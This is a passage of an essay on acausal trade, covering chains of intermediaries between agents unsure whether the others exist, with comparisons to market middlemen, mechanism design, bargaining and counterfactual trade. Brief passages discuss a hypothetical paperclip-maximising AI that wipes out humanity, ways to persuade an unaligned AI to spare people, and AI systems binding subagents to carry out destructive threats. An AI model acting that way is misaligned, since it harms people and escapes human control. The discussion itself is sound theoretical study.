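|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both digits odd (actual) | Exists | Exists | Absent | Absent |
| First odd, second even | Absent | Exists | Exists | Absent |
| Both digits even | Absent | Absent | Exists | Exists |

C1 gives A and C2 each a 50% chance of existing, but knows that B doesn't exist. C2 would give C1 and B each a 50% chance, and would know that A doesn't exist. Each agent can therefore deal only with its neighbours. A knows that neither C2 nor B exists, but this makes no difference to A, because its money comes from C1. C1 relies on C2 not knowing the first digit, just as A relies on C1 not knowing the second. In the actual world, C1 pays A but receives no payment itself.

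### How long a chain can be

The intermediaries are numbered from A's end, so that C1 pays A, C2 pays C1, and B pays the last one, Cn. Suppose that each pays unconditionally, spending the money whether or not its neighbour is there to collect it. Intermediary i pays a_i and has credence q_i that the next agent along will pay it, which requires that agent both to exist and to keep its side of the bargain.

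A needs a_1 to be at least k. Each intermediary needs its expected income to cover what it spends, so C1 needs q_1 × a_2 ≥ a_1, C2 needs q_2 × a_3 ≥ a_2, and so on. B will pay Cn no more than g. Putting these conditions together gives:

g × q_1 × q_2 × … × q_n ≥ k

With one intermediary, this is the earlier condition for a C that spends its money in both worlds. The formula multiplies the credences without assuming that the events are independent, because the credences belong to different agents.

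If every q is one half and g is 1,000 times k, the chain can have at most nine intermediaries. To pay A $1, C1 needs $2 from C2, which needs $4 from C3, and the price doubles at each link until C9 needs $512 from B. A tenth would need $1,024, more than B would have.

| Credence at each link | Most intermediaries if g/k is 1,000 | Most if g/k is 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 65 | 131 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 19 |
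| 0.1 | 3 | 6 |

If each intermediary has a credence of 1/2, a reward a thousand times larger allows only ten more intermediaries. A single intermediary with a low credence can also break a long chain. If one of the nine intermediaries has a credence of 1/4 instead of 1/2, the last one again needs $1,024.

This limit comes mostly from wasted money. In the two-digit example, C1 is as likely to find A, which it pays, as C2, which pays it. If C1 pays A only where A exists, it can break even by paying out exactly what it charges, and C2 can do the same. A chain of such links could be any length. In practice, a neighbour may also default. If each intermediary expects a neighbour that exists to pay only four times in five, each link multiplies the value by 0.8, and the chain can have at most 30 intermediaries.

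### Middlemen in ordinary markets

An economic theory of why goods pass through several middlemen resembles this one in some ways. In *Asymmetric Information and Intermediation Chains*, Glode and Opp (2016) consider a seller who names a single price to a buyer. The good's value to the buyer is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 2, and only the buyer knows the exact figure. The good is worth c < 1 to the seller, so a sale always creates a gain.

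The seller could charge 1 and be certain of a sale. But if c is above zero, it does better by charging 1 + c/2 and risking a refusal. If c is 0.4, for example, it charges 1.2 and loses the sale 20% of the time.

Suppose a middleman joins the trade and knows only whether the buyer's value is above or below 1.5. The middleman charges the buyer 1.5 if it is above and 1 if it is below, and the buyer always accepts. The seller charges the middleman 1, because holding out for 1.5 would succeed only half the time and be worth 0.95 on average. The good now always reaches the buyer. Direct trade is fully efficient only if c is zero or less. One middleman raises this limit on c to 0.5, and two suitably informed middlemen raise it to 0.67.

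Middlemen help because a seller who is very unsure of the buyer's value loses few sales by raising the price slightly, while one who knows the value to within a narrow range loses many. Glode and Opp conclude that each trader should know nearly as much as its neighbours. The two-digit chain has a similar structure, in that A and B would disagree about both digits but no two neighbours hold contradictory beliefs.

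The market middleman differs from C in what it has to know. Glode and Opp (2015), in *Adverse Selection and Intermediation Chains*, an earlier draft of the same work, show that a middleman who knows nothing, or as much as the buyer, does not help, whereas C is useful because it knows nothing about the digit. Everyone in the market also exists, so a seller that can reach the buyer directly may prefer to bypass the middleman. With c at 0.4, the seller would make 1.04 on average by selling directly and only 1 through the middleman. The draft notes that unsophisticated traders often can't reach the most sophisticated ones, and suggests that payments agreed in advance could keep traders from leaving the chain. A can't bypass C because B does not exist.

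Glode, Opp and Zhang (2019) prove in *On the efficiency of long intermediation chains* that, apart from a borderline case, a long enough chain of suitably informed middlemen can make trade fully efficient whenever some set of trading rules that respects the traders' incentives could do so. In an acausal chain with unconditional payments, however, every extra link reduces what B's money can buy.

Market chains can also do harm. In one example from the 2015 draft, a good is worth 0.3 more to the buyer than to the seller, and a direct sale succeeds 30% of the time. Adding a badly placed middleman cuts this to 10%, partly because each trader in the chain tries to profit from the next. Similarly, if each intermediary in an acausal chain insisted on an expected profit of 10% on what it spends, the limit on the chain's length would fall from nine to eight.

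### Bidders who want opposite things

Some absent agents may want A to keep its dollar. Suppose there is a 30% chance that B exists and would gain $1,000 if Omega predicts that A will pay. There is also a 20% chance of an opposed agent that would gain $1,000 if Omega predicts that A will refuse. C acts for B, and a rival intermediary, D, acts for the opposed agent. C and D share these credences, and each must set its money aside whether or not A exists.

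C can offer A up to 0.3 × 1,000 = $300 to pay Omega. D can offer A up to 0.2 × 1,000 = $200 to refuse. Paying Omega costs A a dollar, so C must offer at least $201 to match D's best bid. C can afford this, so A pays Omega. At that price, C needs a fee of at least $670 from B.

D never wins the auction, but its willingness to bid raises A's minimum pay from $1 to $201. C can't count on D staying away, because if C offered only $2, D would gain by offering $5. If C and D merged, they could again offer A just over $1.

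The outcome depends on each side's probability multiplied by its stake, and the number of absent agents makes no difference by itself. If the opposed agent stood to gain $2,000, D could offer $400, and A would keep its dollar in return for at least $299.

Intermediaries on the same side may have to pool their money. Suppose three of them each act for a different agent like B, and each agent has a 10% chance of existing. Each intermediary can contribute up to $100, so only all three together can outbid D. If there were four intermediaries, and their agents each had a 7.5% chance of existing, any three could raise $225, and each might hope the others would pay.

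### Whether the deals take in everyone

Wei Dai asked a much broader version of this question in 2009. He reasoned that two agents that can read each other's code should cooperate, which amounts to adopting common preferences, and that an agent could do the same with a counterpart in another possible world. If agents repeated this step, or made a single global trade, it seemed that all sufficiently intelligent agents in all possible worlds would end up with the same compromise preferences.

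Nesov agreed that the idea has this implication, but said the agents need not change what they individually want. Merging is a way of describing their cooperation. One can describe three cooperating agents as three agents, as two by counting a pair as a unit, or as a single agent. He added that a deal among everyone must improve on what any smaller group could achieve by cooperating on its own, and that an agent's weight in the deal comes from its control over the world.

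The discussion then turned to the core, which in cooperative game theory is the set of outcomes that no group of players can improve on by breaking away. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is in the core even though each player would gain by defecting while the other cooperated. A player who openly leaves the agreement can expect the other to stop cooperating too, so leaving brings no gain.

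The auction between C and D fails Nesov's condition. If nobody traded, A would keep its dollar and the opposed agent, if real, would receive $1,000. C's deal takes away that $1,000. A wider deal could make up for the loss if C collected $1,000 from B if B exists, and paid $1,000 to the opposed agent if that agent exists. C would expect to receive $300 and pay out $200. After giving A its dollar, C would have $99 left on average, the same as in the auction, where it charges B the full $1,000 and pays A $201. The auction gives A the $200 that the wider deal would spend, on average, on compensating the opposed agent.

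A chain of separate deals doesn't automatically produce this result. C has no reason to compensate the opposed agent unless D's bid forces C to spend the money anyway, and even then the money may go to A instead. Chains can connect agents that could never deal directly, but connected agents don't necessarily have an agreement with each other.

### How many possible preferences count

In Nesov's example from the 2009 exchange, an AI system that cares only about paperclips wipes out humanity. It then considers that people might have built a friendly AI system instead. The friendly system would have been willing to make some paperclips in return for help in the world where it was not built. The paperclip maximiser therefore sets aside part of the future for humanity, which it restores from whatever information has survived.

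By then, the maximiser knows that no friendly system exists. If it updates on this, it is in A's position and will refuse. An intermediary could change the maximiser's mind only if the intermediary did not know which system people had built and had paperclips, or the means to make them, to offer.

One reader found the example suspicious and asked why the maximiser would single out human values, which are just one complicated set among so many possible preferences. Nesov answered that the maximiser would weigh preferences roughly by the chance that someone could have launched an AI system with them. Another reader replied that if one looks further back, to a time when humanity might never have evolved, human preferences no longer stand out from all the others.

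Nesov's final answer was that an agent cares about possible agents that would help it in return, not about possible preferences as such. Before the first powerful AI system exists, there might be too little information to work out what most of these agents want, and their wishes might average out to no particular goal. But the maximiser shares a long history with humanity, so it would have a much clearer idea of what a friendly system wanted.

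This answer works well for a chain. C doesn't need to list every possible preference, because it can ignore any customer whose expected fee is too small to affect its offer. But C also has to ignore customers it cannot identify, even if there are enough of them to outbid all the others combined.

Armstrong reaches a single set of preferences by another route. He says a pre-existence deal, covering even agents that cannot exist, would lead all agents to maximise one joint utility function. He treats this as an option but lists several difficulties. Agents would need a shared prior and a standard for how much effort they must make to avoid dealing with logically impossible agents. He also objects that, as insurance, the deal comes too late to benefit anyone who already exists. A chain avoids this objection because it pays A in actual money, but it lets in impossible agents whenever an intermediary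 hasn't done enough mathematics to exclude them.

According to *Acausal normalcy*, checking a proposed global utility function would require showing that no group of civilisations could merge in opposition and overthrow it. A commenter on *Acausal normalcy* is more confident that cooperation across a large universe implies one best compromise morality, and that anyone who departs from it gives up gains from trade. On this view, an agent's own values should have very little effect on what it does.

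*Universes can specialize* proposes something closer to an ordinary market, in which each universe produces whatever it is comparatively best at. This also fits the chain better, because traders in a market keep their own goals. A never comes to care about B, and it would stop helping as soon as someone offered it more to refuse.

### Why small networks do so little

Armstrong also shows how quickly trade can shrink when agents doubt one another's existence. Suppose two agents can each raise the other's utility by x units by lowering their own by x²/2, so each further unit requires a larger sacrifice. If both certainly exist, each should give 1 unit. Each then loses 1/2 and receives 1, for a net gain of 1/2.

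Now suppose each agent assigns probability q to the other's existence. Giving a further unit is worthwhile only while the agent loses less than q by it, so each agent gives q units and loses q²/2 in total. It receives q units with probability q, so it expects to receive q² and to gain q²/2 overall. If q is one half, the expected gain is 1/8, a quarter of the gain when each is certain that the other exists. This is Armstrong's "double decrease", in which a partner that is less likely to exist also gives less if it does.

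A similar effect occurs along a chain if A can choose how much to give. Suppose A can create x units for B at a cost of x²/2, and every intermediary has a credence of one half and pays unconditionally. With one intermediary, the best gift is 1/2 and the expected gain is 1/8, calculated using the credence of the intermediary that pays A. With two, the best gift is 1/4 and the gain is 1/32. Each extra link reduces the gain to a quarter of its previous value, because it halves both the size of the gift and the value of each unit. In Omega's game, A gives either the whole dollar or nothing, so each extra link only about halves the gain.

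If n other agents certainly exist, and A can help each one separately at the same cost as before, A's gain is n/2. This grows only in proportion to n, so adding partners does not by itself produce the effect in reverse. The gain grows faster only if one act can help several agents at a lower total cost than separate acts would. Paying Omega could be such an act if Omega rewarded many agents at once. Their intermediaries could then share the cost of hiring A.

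Armstrong adds that distant agents have only a statistical picture of who exists. An agent with unusual goals can't tell them that it is real, so few of them will offer it anything. Such an agent also has little reason to cooperate, because its choice is almost no evidence of how others will choose. Armstrong thinks there might be no acausal trade if every agent were unusual enough. Elsewhere he allows that there could be so many potential agents that a lot of trade happens anyway. In a chain, B therefore needs to be a common kind of agent, or at least one that an intermediary would think of.

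### Widening the coalition in steps

In an online discussion about rewarding AI systems for treating weaker agents kindly, David Matolcsi suggested managing so many possible partners by starting with the most familiar ones. He had earlier written *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, about whether simulation arguments or acausal trade could lead a hostile AI to leave humanity alive.

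Matolcsi would start with a deal among the winners of the AI race in nearby branches of the quantum multiverse, meaning those that have split off since the day ChatGPT came out. Some winners would be human groups and others AI systems with different goals. This starting point might be a Schelling point for most of the other winners too. Once the members had learned to live together, their coalition could make deals with winners in branches that split off earlier. Later it could extend its deals beyond the quantum multiverse, to worlds with different facts and eventually to worlds with different logic.

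He credits much of this view to a conversation with Richard Ngo. In *A sketch of acausal trade in practice*, Ngo broadly accepts the assumptions behind cooperation between disconnected regions of the universe, but finds that the usual presentations give a poor sense of how it would work. He builds his alternative around "psychohistory", the science in Isaac Asimov's novels that predicts the behaviour of whole societies.

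A coalition that knows its neighbours well could act as an intermediary between them and stranger agents further out, but each extension would probably be less reliable than the last. Suppose payments are unconditional, g is 1,000 times k, and the credences at successive links are 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02. Three links then leave $45 of buying power for each dollar A needs. The fourth reduces this to 90 cents, so the deal fails there.

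Matolcsi has serious doubts about the last stage. He has no idea what would please powerful beings in a world where 2 + 2 = 5. An AI system might assume that simple values are more common than complicated ones, but he doesn't think it could trust that rule in a world where mathematics works differently. It also couldn't assume that evolution had shaped the inhabitants and made a love of torture rare. He thinks this kind of trade is worth trying eventually, but sees a decent chance that it basically won't work.

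Matolcsi's partner in the discussion concedes that nobody can properly imagine some impossible worlds, because imagining them would rely on 2 + 2 being 4. A distant digit of pi is much easier, because C can suppose that it is even without changing the rest of arithmetic. Matolcsi's doubts are therefore a strong objection to a chain that reaches every impossible agent, but a much weaker objection to one that reaches B.

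### Threats that arrive as offers

An absent agent could also use an intermediary to pass on a threat. Suppose B has a policy of destroying $600 worth of C's property in the even world unless A would give Omega the dollar, and offers C no fee. Destroying the property would cost B $50.

B can't threaten A directly, because A knows that B will never be able to hurt it. B can threaten C instead, because C thinks B might be real. If C does nothing, it expects to lose 0.5 × 600 = $300. If it offers A $300 and pays only where A exists, it expects to lose $150. Giving in leaves C $150 better off than defying B, but $150 worse off than if B had no such policy. A receives the same $300 as before, through an ordinary offer of money, and may never learn that the offer began as a threat.

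Threats could also work through longer chains than payments can. B can't pay C more than the $1,000 it gets from Omega, but it might be able to do $1 million of damage. At even odds, that is enough for nineteen intermediaries instead of nine, provided that those nearest B can afford their payments.

C's best protection is to be disposed not to give in. If B predicts that C will not hire A under a threat, B gains nothing from the policy and may lose $50. But C needs to have this disposition before B settles on its policy, and B may try to commit itself first. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that AI systems could make commitments credible by deploying subagents bound to instructions that others can audit. B could use such a subagent to carry out the destruction even when B no longer had any reason to want it. If C were equally committed to refusing, C would lose its property in the even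 world.

C also has to distinguish threats from hard bargaining. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* suggests a way to set the fallback, which is what each side does if negotiations fail. Each side should choose the fallback that is best for itself given the other's, not one meant to hurt the other and win a better deal. The parties then split whatever they can gain beyond that point. By this standard, B's fallback is to leave C's property alone, since destroying it costs B $50 and brings in nothing. C should refuse any deal that leaves it worse off than this fallback would. It can still accept a $600 fee, because B is free to keep its money if they don't agree.

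The rule is harder to apply in a long chain, because only the intermediary next to B faces the threat. The others see a trading partner offering good terms. They could trace those terms back through that partner's code, but they benefit from the trade, so they have little reason to look.

An intermediary can make threats of its own. Suppose there is no chance that an agent like B exists, but a 20% chance that the opposed agent does, and that it gains $1,000 if A keeps its dollar. C could adopt a policy of paying A to give Omega the dollar unless the opposed agent pays C a fee. Hiring A might cost as little as a dollar, and a $900 fee would be worth $180 to C in expectation. The opposed agent should check whether C would still hire A if no fee were possible. C would do so if it were acting for B, but here it has no customer who wants A to pay, so the opposed agent has good reason to refuse.

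## Deciding whether the absent agent is a party to the bargain

So far B has set prices, competed in an auction and made threats, although it does not exist. A may therefore seem to have been bargaining with B, and Garrabrant cautiously says that A "effectively" has. B's wishes decide what C pays A to do, so A acts as a deal with B would have required.

The opposing view is that A trades only with C. Suppose a congregation hires an atheist stonemason to build a shrine. It chooses a design it thinks its god would like, hoping the god will reward it. The mason is sure there is no such god, but the pay is good. Few people would say the mason had made a deal with the god. On this view, B is likewise only an idea in C's head.

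### Four tests

This dispute is partly about words. We can find out how much by asking whether A would act differently if B wanted something else, whether B gives anything up, whether B receives anything, and whether B could refuse. It helps to compare the chain, at the original prices of $300 and $600, with two other cases in which A might pay Omega, one where A is an altruist who cares about B and one where A is updateless and needs no intermediary.

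If B had no use for money, it would pay C nothing for arranging a $1,000 reward, so C would offer A nothing and A would keep its dollar. A's act in the chain therefore follows B's wishes as long as C is right about them.

An altruistic A would respond to B's wishes directly, but caring what happens to an agent A knows is impossible would be an unusual kind of altruism.

An updateless A pays because the policy looked profitable by its own goals before it knew the digit. If B is A in the other case, they have the same goals, so the payment suits B too. But if B is a stranger with different goals, an updateless A has no reason to consider those goals unless it has accepted something like a pre-existence deal.

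The digit is odd, so B gives up nothing in any of the three cases. If the digit were even, B would give C $600 in the chain but keep the whole $1,000 in the other two cases, because the altruist and the updateless payer ask B for nothing.

B doesn't exist, so it cannot refuse an offer. The nearest thing to a refusal is B's program being one that wouldn't pay C, since a well-informed C would then not hire A. There is no equivalent in the other two cases, where A's payment doesn't depend on any decision of B's.

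| | Payment through C | Altruism towards B | Updateless A, no intermediary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would A act differently if B wanted something else? | Yes, if C is right about B | Yes, if A is right about B | Only if B's goals are also A's |
| Does B give anything up? | No, but it would pay $600 if the digit were even | No | No |
| Does B receive anything? | No, but it would keep $400 if the digit were even | No, but it would get $1,000 if the digit were even | No, but it would get $1,000 if the digit were even |
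| Could B refuse? | Yes, by having a program that would not pay C | No | No |

The lack of any actual payment to or from B doesn't settle whether B is a party to the bargain. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan is a party to the arrangement even if the friend repays it and the guarantor never pays anything. But unlike the guarantor, B doesn't exist and hasn't signed anything, so the case for calling it a party depends mostly on the last row of the table.

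The "yes" in that row depends on how C forms its beliefs. Suppose we replace B's program with one that would keep all the money. If C reads the program, it will call off the deal. But if C only knows that agents of this sort pay three times in four, it will hire A whichever program B has. A's payment then depends on what C believes about B, not on B's actual disposition. This second case is much closer to the shrine, because the congregation has no way to check what its god wants.

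Even if B does not exist, C can be right or wrong about what B would do if C works from a definite program for B, because what that program would do does not depend on whether anything runs it. In that case B is more than something C imagines, though A's only trading partner is still C. B has a veto over the deal and some influence on its terms, but no share in what the deal produces.

### Trading with someone who might have been

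Owen Cotton-Barratt makes a bolder proposal, which he calls counterfactual trade. He thinks people can trade directly with agents who would have existed if things had gone differently, and that some ordinary behaviour already resembles such trade.

In his set-up, agents A and B both exist in the actual situation, X. A can easily picture a different situation, Y, which contains similar agents A′ and B′, and B′ can picture X just as easily. A helps B, and B′ helps A′. The trade is between A and B′, and it makes sense only if A cares about A′ and B′ cares about B.

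For example, suppose a man's neighbour has lost her job. He imagines being out of work instead, and expects she would have helped him. He helps her now as his side of a bargain with the neighbour he imagines.

Cotton-Barratt gives two reasons why someone might do this. The first is that they care about the people in Y, which he finds at least plausible given some beliefs about a large multiverse. The second is that it may be a good rule of thumb. Finding real trading partners across a multiverse is extremely hard, because one would have to judge how likely each world is and whether its inhabitants would ever think of ours. A few vivid alternatives are much easier to reason about, and acting as though one were trading with them may come closer to the ideal policy than any other equally simple rule.

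He uses the idea to explain the golden rule. Treating others as you would like them to treat you is roughly what you would agree to if you traded with your counterparts in a situation where your positions were reversed. The idea could also explain why people feel less obliged to strangers than to neighbours, since it is easier to imagine swapping places with a neighbour and to believe that the neighbour would imagine it too. He offers this only as a possible explanation of these attitudes.

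One commenter argued that A can't trade with B′, because counterfactual people don't exist and B′ is therefore a figment of A's imagination. He allowed that trade might be possible without contact, but only if both sides are real.

The replies cited a familiar remark, "I know they would have done the same for me." Someone who helps a friend in trouble may say this even if they never expect repayment. The critic answered that this friend is real, and that helping without expecting repayment is altruism, not trade. Another commenter tried to distinguish the real friend, who receives the help, from an imagined one, who returns it in an imagined situation. On this account, the helper benefits because the real friend resembles the imagined one and so will probably help if the helper ever gets into trouble. The critic thought this was a remarkably convoluted way to describe helping a member of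 one's own group.

A further reply went back to the two reasons. The first was that if there is a large multiverse, "they" are real people elsewhere in it, and picturing them gives some evidence that they exist. The second was that if there isn't, dealing with an imagined partner is a convenient rule of thumb for trading with other real people who do the same. The critic answered the first by saying that people in other branches are not counterfactual if those branches exist. Another reader similarly said that the multiverse version is simply acausal trade. That seems right, and it leaves the rule of thumb as the only reason that involves an absent partner.

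Neither reason helps A much with the digit of pi. The digit is odd in every branch, so there is no B elsewhere in the multiverse. The friend example relies on the chance that the real friend will return the favour later, but this digit will never turn out to be even. An agent that follows a rule of thumb might still gain over many different digits, if it is sometimes the beneficiary. But as Armstrong argued, an A that already has its proof when it first hears of the deal gains nothing from it.

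A different reader asked what it means for positions to be reversed. A slave owner in the early 19th century could hardly have been a slave in an otherwise similar world, because either the society that assigned those positions or the two people themselves would have had to be different. Cotton-Barratt agreed that the idea is underspecified, and suggested that people in such cases would be less sure of having a partner and so would want a larger reward for a given sacrifice. He added that the two situations need not mirror each other, as long as the slave holds some power over the owner in the other one. B does not meet even this looser condition, because if the digit were even, B would have $1,000 but A would not exist for B to help.

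The critic's demand that both sides be real is close to the rule A already follows, and the chain satisfies it for A because C is real. C treats B as possibly real, like someone who posts an offer to an address without knowing whether anyone lives there. The offer is sincere, and the sender may have good reason to spend money on the assumption that the resident will accept, but if the house is empty, nobody has accepted the offer.

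### Compromising with a type one is not

Standard game theory has a similar case, in which a real party must take account of someone who isn't there because the other side can't rule that person out. Myerson (1983), in *Mechanism Design by an Informed Principal*, considers a principal who designs a mechanism, a set of rules for other people to follow. The principal has private information, called its type. To hide its type, the principal must choose the same mechanism whatever its type is, even though its type may affect which mechanism it prefers.

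*Neo-Optimum* (Mylovanov and Tröger, 2025) illustrates the problem with a worker who proposes a contract to an employer. The worker produces either $1,000 or $2,000 a week (all figures here are chosen for convenience), and only the worker knows which. Either type can also take on extra tasks that are worth nothing to the employer. Each unit costs the $1,000 worker $1,000 in effort but the $2,000 worker only $500.

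If the employer could recognise a $2,000 worker, that worker could ask for $2,000 and do no extra tasks. But the employer cannot tell the workers apart, and a $1,000 worker would ask for the same wage, so the employer would lose money on average and should refuse. The $2,000 worker can instead offer to do one unit of extra tasks for $2,000, which leaves it with $1,500 after the cost of its effort. The $1,000 worker would gain nothing by copying this offer, because its higher cost of effort would leave it with $1,000, the same as it would earn from ordinary work.

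By Myerson's principle of inscrutability, the two types can make the same proposal here. Either type can propose a contract with two options, $1,000 for ordinary work or $2,000 for work with one unit of extra tasks, and choose between them once the employer has agreed. Each type ends up with the same pay as before, but the proposal doesn't reveal which type made it. Mylovanov and Tröger explain that this works generally. If different types would propose different mechanisms, they could all propose a "grand" mechanism that lets the principal choose one of those mechanisms later. We can therefore assume without loss of generality that every type makes the same proposal.

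The $2,000 worker's contract now contains an option meant for a $1,000 worker, although the $2,000 worker knows they will never use that option. A is in a similar position, since the terms offered to A also make sense only because of an agent that A knows does not exist.

Both types could also ask for the average wage and do no extra tasks. If the employer thinks there is a 3/4 chance that the worker is the more productive type, this wage is $1,750, and the $2,000 worker prefers it to the $1,500 they would otherwise keep. If the chance is 1/4, the average wage is $1,250, and that worker does better with the extra tasks. Mylovanov and Tröger's solution always selects whichever arrangement the more productive type prefers. They prove that it includes every neutral optimum, Myerson's own solution to the problem.

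Either way, a real $2,000 worker gets less than $2,000 because the employer can't rule out a worker who doesn't exist. The absent worker receives none of the difference. With the extra tasks, $500 is wasted, and with the average wage, the employer keeps $250, much as Omega keeps A's dollar.

*Mechanism Design with Informational Punishment* (2022) points out that the inscrutability principle may fail when the principal proposes replacing an existing arrangement, because the principal can gain by signalling its type through the proposal. The principle holds again if the players have a suitable way of using information to punish anyone who rejects the proposal.

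### Bargaining when both sides have secrets

In the job example, one side proposes and the other accepts or refuses. *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information* (Myerson, 1984) extends Nash's bargaining solution to two people who may each have private information. Myerson's Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), gives a simple example of the difficulty. An object is worth either $0 or $80 to its seller, and either $100 or $20 to a buyer. Each knows only their own value and thinks the other's two values are equally likely.

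A mediator might ask the buyer and seller how much they value the object and set the price halfway between their answers whenever a sale would benefit both. But a seller who values the object at $0 would have a reason to lie. If the buyer is honest, the seller can expect to make $30 by telling the truth and $45 by claiming a value of $80.

The mediator can remove this temptation by making some sales fail. Suppose it keeps the same prices but lets a sale go through only five times in eight when an $80 seller meets a $100 buyer, at $90, or a $0 seller meets a $20 buyer, at $10. Lying then earns no more than honesty. An honest $80 seller who meets a $100 buyer makes $6.25 on average instead of $10. It loses the other $3.75 because, as far as the mediator can tell, it might be a $0 seller who is lying.

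Myerson chooses different prices, $80 and $20, which allow these sales to succeed five times in six. The traders then miss a worthwhile sale only one time in twelve overall, but an $80 seller makes no profit. That seller can't easily avoid this by proposing different terms, because the buyer might take a new offer as a sign that the seller is the $0 type and will soon concede more.

Myerson's bargaining solution is fair and efficient when gains are measured in "virtual utility", a scale that exaggerates the difference between a person's real type and any false type that might imitate it. A seller who values the object at $80 bargains as though it were worth more, so the solution can count as efficient even though some good sales fail. Myerson (1986) argues more generally in *Negotiation in games* that private information can explain why strikes, delays and lawsuits happen even in an efficiently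 designed system. The dollar that A gives Omega is a loss of this kind, since everyone had good reason to make the deal.

### How far the comparison goes

In all these cases, one party's uncertainty gives weight to someone absent, and this affects the outcome for the party that knows the truth. The uncertainty can even lead an informed party to act as it would have wished before it learned anything. Mylovanov and Tröger's *Mechanism Design by an Informed Principal*, which shares its main title with Myerson's 1983 article, shows that a principal can sometimes carry out the contract that was best for it ex ante. Similarly, the chain leads an updating A to pay whenever an agent with C's credence would have committed to paying. But the paper's result requires private values, meaning that the principal's information doesn't directly affect what the others gain. The chain doesn't meet this condition,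 because whether A or B exists determines whether C loses $300 or gains $600.

The two cases also differ in who benefits from the doubt. The $2,000 worker loses money because of the employer's doubts and would gladly prove its type if it could, whereas A profits from C's doubts. Showing C the proof could eliminate that profit, so A is happy to leave C in doubt.

The absent worker passes the first of the four tests almost as well as B does. If the extra tasks would have cost the $1,000 worker $2,000 a unit, half a unit would have been enough to deter it, and the real worker would have saved $250. Yet nobody would say the real worker had made a bargain with the absent one. Responding to an absent agent's preferences is therefore not enough to make it a party. B has a somewhat better claim because, unlike the absent worker, it would give something in return for what it gets.

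However, the two workers are types of one player, and so are the two sellers. Before learning its type, each player would have had a stake in how both of its types fared, so we can speak of a compromise between them. Garrabrant's A and B are separate agents, and A never had a stake in B. If we treat them as one agent facing two cases, as Nesov did, the chain looks much more like Myerson's problem, and A's payment is part of a compromise between two versions of A. If we treat them as separate agents, A has simply done a job for C, and B's role was to be the kind of customer C was willing to bet on.
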